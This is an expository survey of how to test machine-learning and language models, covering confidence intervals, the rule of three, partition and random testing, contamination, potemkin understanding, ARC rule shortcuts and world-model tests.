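Most models fail some of their tests, and the tester then wants to estimate how often they are right. If a model answers a share a of N independent questions correctly, the *standard error* of that share is √(a(1 − a)/N). The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. To get a margin of m, the tester therefore needs

N = 1.96² × a(1 − a)/m².

For a model that is right about half the time, a margin of error of three percentage points requires 1,068 questions, and a margin of one point requires 9,604. At 90 per cent accuracy, the same margins require 385 and 3,458. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that on a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a two-point gap between models is often small enough to be noise.

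An accuracy estimate doesn't identify the procedure. Three wrong answers in a thousand would fit the short-carry model, but they would also fit a school algorithm that makes random errors on 0.3 per cent of sums. To tell the two apart, the tester has to look at which sums went wrong.

The formula for the interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula misleads on small benchmarks. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100 per cent, as if the test had proved the model perfect. If it gets 19, the interval runs from 85 to 105 per cent. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals in their simulations contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time.

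Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 per cent, or a Bayesian interval. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. Their simplest Bayesian method assumes that all accuracies were equally likely before the test. On that assumption, the probability that the failure rate exceeds p after n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. The failure rate therefore has about a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/n, the limit given by the rule of three.

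### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume independent results, but benchmarks often include several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less evidence than ten about different passages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a standard correction from survey sampling. If each source supplies k questions and results from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + ρ(k − 1) times what it would be if the results were independent. With 100 passages, ten questions on each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the thousand questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones.

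Repeating a question raises the same problem, because more answers to one question provide little information about the others. *evalci* cites a finding that standard errors that account for repetition can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as discarding eight-ninths of the questions.

The tester can estimate the correlation from the results. One method takes each pair of questions from the same source, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds these products to the variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates this method to a model that gives each passage its own random effect on the score. The correction needs many sources, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the correction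 gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, while a Bayesian model of the passages gave intervals of the right width.

This kind of correction does not help after a perfect score, because every deviation is zero and the data contain no evidence of correlation. The tester has to judge how related the questions are from how they were produced, and the cautious choice is to count sources instead of questions. If the supplier wrote 50 sums and made 20 trivial variants of each, the thousand correct answers may only show that the failure rate is below 5.8 per cent.

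### Random tests and tests from every class

Random sums contain few long carries, so it seems better to divide the domain into classes and test some members of each. Software engineers call this *partition testing*. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared it with the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole domain. If class i has failure rate pᵢ and gets nᵢ tests, all nᵢ tests pass with probability (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ. The product of these probabilities over all classes is the probability that partition testing finds no failures. For n random tests and an overall failure rate p, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ.

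Hamlet and Taylor built on simulations that Duran and Ntafos published in 1984. In one set-up, partition testing runs one test in each of 25 classes. Each class has a 2 per cent chance of failing almost always, and otherwise it fails less than 5 per cent of the time. Partition testing found failures more often than random testing with the same number of tests, but Duran and Ntafos calculated that 32 random tests would find failures as often as the 25 partition tests. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class, and random testing was always at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing.

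They found that partition testing worked little better when the members of a class all succeeded or all failed together, although they had expected it to work best then. Having some classes that failed often and that random inputs rarely reached helped much more. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by taking more tests from regions where failures can occur.

If a tester draws one of the 59,049 carry patterns with equal probability, the short-carry model has an 8.6 per cent chance of failing on it. For a random sum, the chance is 0.3 per cent. So 34 random patterns are as likely to expose the fault as 952 random sums, mainly because columns that sum to 9 are more than three times as common in random patterns.

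Passing those 34 tests wouldn't justify a low estimate of the failure rate on random sums, because the tests aren't distributed like random sums. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between looking for failures, where strange inputs are useful, and gaining confidence, where the inputs have to resemble normal use. They calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million successful tests on typical inputs. If partition testing is about as good as random testing, passing one test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

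A tester can combine the two aims by giving each class a share of the tests equal to its probability. If this gives every class a whole number of tests, it is at least as likely to find a failure as random testing, because a weighted geometric mean of the classes' success rates can't exceed their weighted arithmetic mean. The rule of three therefore still holds. But the rare classes get very few tests, so most of the advantage in finding long carries is lost.

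Hamlet and Taylor also point out that tests which exposed faults have no further significance once the programmer has corrected those faults. Similarly, if a developer finds that a model loses long carries and trains it on the sums it got wrong, its later success on those sums is weak evidence that it will get other sums right.

In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) tried to calculate how many tests would guarantee that a program is correct with a given probability, without relying on a distribution of normal use. Hamlet and Taylor later returned to the idea and found that partition testing did even worse by this standard. To be confident that the whole domain contains no faults, a tester has to be still more confident about each class, so dividing the domain increases the number of tests needed. They admit that the assumptions behind this theory are more questionable,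 and that the number of tests it requires would never be practical.

### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider systems such as flight controls, which might be required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

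They also ask whether developers could do better by correcting each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six successive versions. On a fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement. The last would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal operating speed.

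Testing takes so long partly because the system handles so many inputs. A flight computer that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure, or 34 years at a million tests a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that real systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one.

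A company's accounts are an easier case. If the company adds a million pairs of numbers a year and wants fewer than one error a year on average, the model's failure rate must be below one in a million. Showing this takes about three million tests without an error. A computer can generate that many sums and check the answers. If a person had to write and mark each question, even the 2,995 tests needed for a rate of 0.1 per cent would take a lot of work.

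### Grading a test set by what a learner can infer from it

The rule of three applies to a single model that was fixed before the tester drew the sample. Under Weyuker's standard, a test set is adequate if someone could infer the program from it. This raises a different problem, because the inferred program is chosen to fit the tests. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning addresses this problem. It allows an inferred rule to have an error rate of up to ε and allows the learner to miss that target with probability δ.

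Suppose there are H candidate procedures. One with a failure rate above ε passes m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate passes them all is therefore at most H × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With one candidate and δ = 0.05, this gives the rule of three again. With the same δ and ε = 0.1 per cent, a million candidates require about 16,800 tests, compared with 3,000 for one candidate. After that many tests, the tester can trust any candidate that fits the results, even one chosen because it fits.

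*Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* (Walkinshaw, 2011) uses this theory to grade test sets. The tester generates a random test set A, runs the program on it, and has a learning algorithm infer a model of the program from the results. The tester then draws a second set, B, from the same distribution and checks the model's predictions against the program's output. If the model is wrong on less than a fraction ε of B, then A is approximately adequate. If a way of generating tests produces such sets with probability at least 1 − δ, Walkinshaw calls its test sets "probably approximately adequate".

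The theory can also estimate the size of A in advance, but the estimates are large. For finite automata with an alphabet of three letters and tests of up to seven letters, Walkinshaw counts about 10⁷⁷²² candidates. With ε and δ both at 10 per cent, the estimate is 177,810 tests. Only 3,280 different strings have seven letters or fewer, so the tester could try them all. The bound holds for any distribution and any learner whose answer fits the data, and Walkinshaw stresses that it is a worst case.

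Walkinshaw tested a small simulator of SSH, a program for secure connections between computers, with random sequences of up to 13 commands. A model inferred from one set of 42,410 sequences was tested on a second set of the same size. It correctly predicted whether the simulator would accept a sequence in 42,402 cases, or 99.98 per cent. But random commands rarely make sense in order, so the simulator accepted only eight sequences in the second set, and a model that rejected every sequence would have had the same score.

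Walkinshaw therefore also averaged two success rates, one for valid sequences and one for invalid ones. The inferred model correctly classified five of the eight valid sequences and nearly all the invalid ones, which lowered its score to 81 per cent. The first score was a correct estimate for random sequences of commands, but nobody uses SSH by sending commands at random.

Fraser and Walkinshaw also warn that A and B can both miss a rare but crucial behaviour, so that the model inferred from A looks accurate on B. As a partial remedy, they require the tests to execute every branch of the program's code. A trained network has no comparable list of branches to test.

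Testers often have only a small set of hand-picked cases, not a random sample. For such sets, Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, replace the second sample with *cross-validation*. They split the test set into several parts, infer a model from all but one, check it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. On 18 pieces of Java code, test sets that scored higher by this measure found significantly more faults than sets built to satisfy the usual criteria. This is good evidence that the score is useful for choosing tests, but without random sampling the score doesn't give a limit on the failure rate.

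### When the model may have seen the test

If the test items were in the training data, the rule of three no longer applies, because training favours models that get those items right. The PAC bound allows for a procedure chosen to fit the sample, but the sample size it requires depends on the number of candidate procedures. For the fourteen-gigabyte model, which has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 78 trillion sums.

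Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn from a model's answers alone when the test items may have been in training. Talwar finds that the evaluator can estimate accuracy reliably only when a few inputs carry nearly all the probability. Talwar measures this concentration by the total probability of all inputs outside the t most probable. The faster that total shrinks as t grows, the more *amenable* the distribution is to evaluation.

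Talwar proves that no weaker condition is enough by constructing two predictors. Let U be the set of distinct inputs in a test of k items. Both predictors are right on every input in U, but outside U one is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees the same answers from both, so it must give both the same accuracy estimate. Their true accuracies differ by q, the probability that a new input falls outside U, so the estimate is off by at least q/2 for one of them. If the evaluator's error is never more than e, then q is at most 2e, which means that at most k inputs carry at least 1 − 2e of the probability.

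A test of a thousand random ten-digit sums leaves almost all ten-digit sums untested. The school addition algorithm would answer all thousand correctly, but so would a table that holds only those sums and gives wrong answers to all others. Both would produce the same test results, although the algorithm's accuracy over all ten-digit sums is 100 per cent and the table's is close to zero. Any estimate of accuracy based only on those results could therefore be off by about 50 percentage points. An evaluator who ran no test and always answered "50 per cent" would never be off by more than 50 points.

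Some distributions are much more favourable. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, in which 1,000 words account for nearly three-quarters of the text and 10,000 for nearly 93 per cent. A transit agency's chatbot is another example, because many passengers will ask it the price of a monthly pass. The agency should test that question even if it appeared many times in training, because it wants to know how well the chatbot will serve its users.

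Even then, a sample that isn't fresh is far less efficient, because a model could make its errors on inputs that are more common in reality than in the sample. If 1,000 equally relevant inputs carry all the probability and there are two possible answers, Talwar's formula gives about 15 million samples as enough to estimate accuracy within three percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A fresh sample needs at most 1,068. The formula gives only an upper limit, but Talwar shows that in the worst case the number of samples has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

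Talwar acknowledges that the impossibility proof assumes a very adversarial learner. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that is right on the test items and wrong everywhere else. In image recognition studies that Talwar cites, models scored noticeably lower on new images than on the old benchmark, but their ranking stayed largely the same. An old benchmark may therefore still be useful for ranking models even when it no longer measures their accuracy.

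Talwar also shows that further queries to the model can help for some kinds of function. For addition, a simpler solution is to have a computer generate new sums and their answers. Even if a model had trained on a billion random ten-digit sums, the chance that a new random test of a thousand included any of them would be about one in 80 million.

New samples don't help when the distribution keeps producing the same items. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a neural network that McCoy and Griffiths had prepared to learn artificial languages from a few examples. Each language is a set of strings that follow some rule. For one language, A2en, the million test samples contained only ten distinct strings. Nearly 96 per cent of the samples were "a" or "aa", both of which were in the training set.

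This distribution is well suited to random sampling, so the test gives a good estimate of the network's average performance on it. The test is much weaker evidence of whether the network learned the rule, because at most eight of the strings were new to it. Across 56 languages, Well and colleagues found that the network tended to do better where more of the test samples repeated training strings, with a correlation of 0.75 for training sets of ten strings. In the language aABb, only six of the 13,717 distinct test strings were in the training set, and the network's test performance got worse as training continued.

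Well and colleagues also tested the network on a language in which each string is n a's followed by n b's. McCoy and Griffiths had scored it on the 25 most frequent strings, those with n from 1 to 25. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had n = 16, the network scored perfectly on these 25 strings. When Well and colleagues tried every n up to 1,000, it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38.

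Finding this by random testing would have been slow. At each step, a string in this language grows longer with probability 2/3, so n exceeds 38 with probability (2/3)³⁸, or about one in five million. A million random strings would have an 18 per cent chance of including one with n above 38.

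## Which instances tell a general procedure from a shortcut?

The network that Well and colleagues tested couldn't count far beyond the length of its longest training string, and anyone who suspected this could have shown it with a handful of longer strings. This suggests choosing tests by listing the wrong procedures the model might plausibly have learned and finding, for each, an instance on which it gives a different answer from the right procedure. One instance can distinguish several wrong procedures from the right one, as a single ten-digit sum did for the three wrong ways of adding.

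When two rules disagree on very few test instances, a model can score almost perfectly with the wrong one. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, faced this problem when they taught language models an invented word, "bnik", from examples of who did and didn't have bnik of the apples. Suppose having bnik of the apples means having more than 5 but not exactly 7. A model that has learned "more than 5" would be wrong only about people with 7 apples, which is about one case in a hundred if there are 100 apples. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping any concept that differed from a simpler one on three inputs or fewer. A tester who can't choose the concept can instead include questions about people with 7 apples.

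Their results also suggest writing down first the rival rules that are simpler than the right one and still fit nearly all the training data. These are the most likely rivals if simple rules are easier for models to learn. The largest model they tested was right 90 per cent of the time on concepts that needed one logical or arithmetical operator, but only 74 per cent on those that needed five.

### Agreeing with the wrong noun

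English verbs agree with their subjects, so "the dogs in the park bark" is correct and "the dogs in the park barks" is not. In most sentences the subject is the nearest noun before the verb, so a learner could get most sentences right by making the verb agree with that noun.

In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained small networks on sentences that fit both rules. Each network learned from 9,600 sentences, such as "the singer by the dancer sings". The nouns in each sentence were either all singular or all plural. The sentences also fit the rule "agree with the first noun", and a network could have handled them by memorising which nouns go with which verb forms.

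The test sentences distinguished these possibilities. In "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades", the subject is singular, but the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, so a network that matched the verb to either of them would choose "trade". To detect memorised noun-verb pairs, Hobbs and McCoy chose 10 of the 40 nouns for each verb and never used them in the same training sentence as that verb. Combining the two features, misleading nouns and withheld noun-verb pairs, gave four test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A network was right about a sentence pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

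| Test set | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest or first noun | Memorised noun–verb pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs, all nouns match | right | right | right |
| New pairs, all nouns match | right | right | guesses |
| Familiar pairs, other nouns differ | right | wrong | right |
| New pairs, other nouns differ | right | wrong | guesses |

Hobbs and McCoy trained 320 networks on data that varied in how predictable a verb's subject was. All of them scored at or near 100 per cent on the test set most like the training data, which had familiar subject-verb pairs and other nouns that matched the subject in number. When any subject was about equally likely with any verb in training, the networks did well on new pairs but poorly when the other nouns differed in number from the subject. When each verb nearly always had the same subject, they did well with differing nouns but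 not with new pairs. Only the networks trained on data between these extremes were nearly perfect on all four test sets, which combined familiar or new pairs with matching or differing nouns.

These sets rule out "nearest noun" and "first noun" together, so a failure doesn't show which one a network has learned. A sentence such as "By the protectors the trader by the teacher trades" would separate them, because the nearest noun is now singular and the first is still plural. A tester also needs more than one sentence of each kind, since a network can get about half the pairs right by guessing.

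Earlier tests of language models used the same idea. HANS (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models could do well on the usual benchmark by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS therefore includes pairs where this assumption fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", and leading models of the time did very badly on them. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, for which experts make small changes to existing test questions, usually ones that change the right answer. *CheckList*, from the same year, borrows from software engineering and tests one capability at a time instead of giving a single overall score.

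### Exams made for people

A short exam often shows whether a student has understood, even though teachers rarely list every wrong procedure the student might follow. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and what would have to be true for it to work for models.

Let X be the set of text strings relevant to a concept, such as all poems that might be haikus. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to the strings that are valid under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h contains every interpretation a person might have, and F_l contains every interpretation a language model might have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of questions such that the only f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S is f\* itself. A keystone set is therefore an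 adequate test set when the rivals to f\* are the ways people misunderstand the concept.

Suppose a haiku is any three-line poem whose lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people misunderstand this in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three-line poem with 17 syllables, and some accept any three-line poem.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 6-6-5 poem a haiku? |
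|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | no |
| The pattern is 5-8-5 | yes | no |
| Any 17 syllables | no | yes |
| Any three lines | yes | yes |

A person who rejects both poems can't have any of the three misunderstandings, so the two poems form a keystone set. But a model that ignores syllables and accepts any poem about blossom, frogs or the moon would also pass the exam if both test poems were about income tax, even though it would reject a correct haiku on the same subject.

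Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. A model has it if it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but its interpretation isn't f\*. They conclude that an exam valid for people is also valid for models if F_l = F_h, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that every misunderstanding a model might have is one a person might also have. Examiners know a good deal about F_h from marking students' work, but they have much less experience of F_l.

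Predicting a model's score on more questions of the same kind doesn't require this condition. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that answers 95 per cent of a random sample of exam questions correctly should do about as well on another sample from the same source. But people usually set exams to find out what someone can do outside the exam.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common potemkin understanding is, using a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to decide whether given examples fitted the concept, write examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In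 one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they misclassified about 27 per cent of examples (a failure rate of 0.55, scaled so that guessing scores 1) and failed in 40 per cent of their attempts to write examples and 40 per cent of their attempts to edit them. The error rate for writing examples ranged from 23 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62 per cent for Qwen2-VL.

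A definition alone may be too weak a keystone, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated larger keystone sets that added classification questions to the definition. They counted a model as understanding the concept if it then answered ten further classification questions correctly. The larger sets improved the results only modestly.

They also tested whether the models' misunderstandings were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, less than 2 per cent. A model that contradicts itself doesn't have a single interpretation f, so the framework describes it only loosely, and some of its errors may be slips rather than misunderstandings.

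A second, automated test has the same difficulty. After correctly answering a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, a model had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. Its grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time. That count includes slips as well as misunderstandings, but Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that the model must have gone wrong somewhere whenever its grade conflicts with its answer, and that the test misses cases in which the model makes the same mistake twice.

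### Is a definition a keystone?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept but misuses it may be failing the way people do. The post also points out that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone set. This gap is serious because F_h may be large, as the many bugs in children's subtraction suggest.

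The post is also right that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the questions to people. They give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but without a human comparison, the results don't establish that the models' misunderstandings are unlike human ones. Still, for these seven models, a correct definition was poor evidence of correct use.

The post suggests that the scaling was meant to make the numbers bigger. Doubling the error rate makes it easy to compare a model with guessing, but readers can easily take 0.55 to mean that the models got more than half the examples wrong. The post's correction halves all three columns, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the one for classification, so it wrongly reports error rates of 20 per cent for writing and editing.

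The seven models are now old, and newer ones are much better at applying a definition given in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a test with 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a term an unusual meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0 per cent. This task is easier than the one Mancoridis and colleagues set, because the models didn't have to recall the definition. Other researchers have used visual puzzles to test whether a model can work out a rule and then use it in several ways.

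### Right answers from unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and applies it to a new input. The usual score counts only correct output grids. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around concepts such as "inside and outside", and also asked them to state the rule they had used.

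When OpenAI's o3 was given the grids as numbers, it solved 76 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people solved from pictures. But for about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers, the rule it stated was wrong or relied on a pattern the puzzle's designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

In one puzzle, the right output is the colour in the middle of a row, and each colour has an arbitrary code number. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a different rule which, when every colour occurs once, amounts to sorting the code numbers and returning the second smallest. That rule fits the examples and gave the right answer. Both rules give 4 for the row 2, 4, 7, but for 2, 7, 4 the middle colour is 7 and the sorting rule still gives 4. Once a model has stated its rule, the tester can write an instance where that rule and the intended one give different answers,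 to check whether the model follows the rule it stated.

Such a check is worthwhile because a stated rule may not describe how the model found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model used the rule. They also had to grade the rules by hand, and when four of them graded the same rules independently, pairs of graders agreed 85 per cent of the time. They could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People might also have used the same shortcuts as the models if they had seen numbers instead of pictures.

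A model's stated rules can also show more competence than its answers do. When o3 worked from pictures and could run code, its stated rule was the intended one for 40 per cent of the puzzles, but its output grid was correct for only 29 per cent.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the potemkin tests to ARC and tried them on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 400 puzzles, the model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent.

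Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Chance also played a large part. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another test, the program's output matched that answer only 21 per cent of the time. They take this as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. A program that was right on every input would disagree with every wrong answer, which makes the low figure less striking. But it does show that most of these mistakes didn't come from consistently applying a subtly wrong program.

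The most useful result for choosing instances is that all five models did worst on the faulty pairs that came from people. These were either real mistakes or errors that the puzzle's designer thought up. Beger and colleagues made the other faulty pairs by recolouring part of a grid, taking pairs from other puzzles, or altering the program for the rule, as in mutation testing. On 50 new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47 per cent of the human errors, but no more than about 3 per cent of any other kind. People's errors often follow a related but wrong version of the rule, so they are closer to plausible rival rules than arbitrary changes are. Some may fit a different rule that also explains the examples, in which case accepting them isn't clearly a mistake.

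Another way to test whether a model has learned a general rule is to give it several test inputs for the same puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote programs for 1,600 new puzzles and used them to generate ten test inputs for each. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23 per cent. Its average over all inputs was 63 per cent, so a benchmark with one test input per puzzle would have far overstated how many rules it could apply reliably.

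The failures seem to be concentrated in some of the puzzles. If every answer had had the same independent 63 per cent chance of being right, the model would have solved all ten inputs on only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. It probably had the right rule, or one close to it, for some puzzles and a partial rule for many others. If the inputs are a random sample, even ten correct answers rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent.

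Three examples of a puzzle, like a small set of test instances, fit many different rules. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test inputs on 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it solved all ten on 58 per cent.

### Two routes to the same corner

If a finite automaton can describe a task, testers can derive the test instances from the task itself. By the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, for any two states of the task's smallest automaton, some continuation is valid from one state but not the other. Chow's method for testing software uses these continuations to tell states apart. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to models that generate sequences.

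Researchers had usually tested such models by checking whether the next step was valid. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show how weak that test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high and a model picks one at random without keeping track of the board. Its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The tester has to follow the game until a column fills up to see that the model ignores the board.

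Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests with longer continuations. In the *compression* test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, two sequences lead to different states, and the model should identify the continuations that are valid after only one sequence.

They tried these on transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes chose a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same corner with the same destination, it allowed the same continuations only 10 per cent of the time, and it recognised only 20 per cent of the continuations that separate different states. A model trained on random walks through the city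 recognised 100 per cent of those separating continuations, to the nearest per cent, but allowed the same continuations after equivalent routes only half the time.

These errors might have been occasional mistakes by a model that had learned the right map. To test this, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate. They then drew one street map from the corrupted routes and another from the model's routes. The map from the corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map, which included streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers over other streets.

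The lack of a coherent map matters when there is a detour. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still completed about half its routes when the chance was 75 per cent.

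GPT-4 showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined every seat. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21 per cent of the time.

The compression and distinction tests expose any procedure that confuses two states or treats one state as two, so researchers can use them without listing rival procedures. However, the tests require an exact description of the correct automaton, which exists for street maps and board games but not for most of what people ask language models to do.

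### Rivals nobody listed

When no such description exists, the tests can only be as good as the list of rival rules. The agreement study leaves one rival untested. In all its test sentences the subject is the second of three nouns, so a network that made the verb agree with the second noun, whenever there was one, would get all four sets right. The same rule fits every training sentence. A network using it would fail on a sentence such as "the singer by the dancers sings". Hobbs and McCoy have some reason to doubt that their networks learned this rule, since the networks did well only when word pairings gave clues to the subject, but the test sentences don't rule it out.

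A tester can look for such gaps by searching for failures without first guessing their cause. For addition, a computer can generate random sums and check the answers. It would need about 320 sums on average to find one that the short-carry model gets wrong. Suppose it finds 3,405,321,647 + 2,362,148,355. The computer can then change one digit at a time and see whether the error remains. Changing the 2 in the ten-thousands column of the first number to a 3 makes no difference. Changing the 3 in the hundreds column of the second number to a 2 removes the error, because that column no longer sums to 9 and the carry stops there. A few dozen such changes would show that the error depends on a carry into three columns that sum to 9. The tester has then discovered a rival and can test sums with longer carries to find out how far it extends.

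Searches for failures are faster when they are guided towards likely ones. Vafa and colleagues used the model's own ranking of legal turns to steer it onto routes it would hardly ever have chosen. In *PotARCin*, some of the faulty pairs combine an input with another example's output, chosen because it looks similar to the right one. The errors people made in the same study show that people are also a good source of likely failures.

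Searching for failures is harder when nobody can check a whole answer, as with a long proof. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes accepting an answer if no adversary can find a specific error in it within a fixed budget. A person or a weaker model then only has to judge whether an alleged error is real. This lets testers search for failures on more tasks, but a wrong answer is still accepted if every adversary misses the mistake.

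A search for errors that finds none doesn't put an upper limit on the model's failure rate, because the instances it tries aren't a random sample from normal use. The result is stronger evidence if the search is good at finding faults, which a tester can measure by first running it on models with known faults. If the search can't find the lost carries in a model deliberately trained to lose them, then finding no errors in another model with the same budget is very little evidence that the other model has none.

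## What can be tested by checking properties instead of known answers?

A computer can supply the right answer to any addition problem, but a person has to judge each translation or summary, and for some questions nobody knows the right answer. Software engineers call this difficulty in checking outputs the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is right.

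Sometimes a second program can serve as the oracle. In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes (2000) describe two programs they wrote that use different methods to decide whether a set of logical statements contradicts itself. Comparing the two on random inputs exposed three bugs. But people often use language models for tasks that no other program does well.

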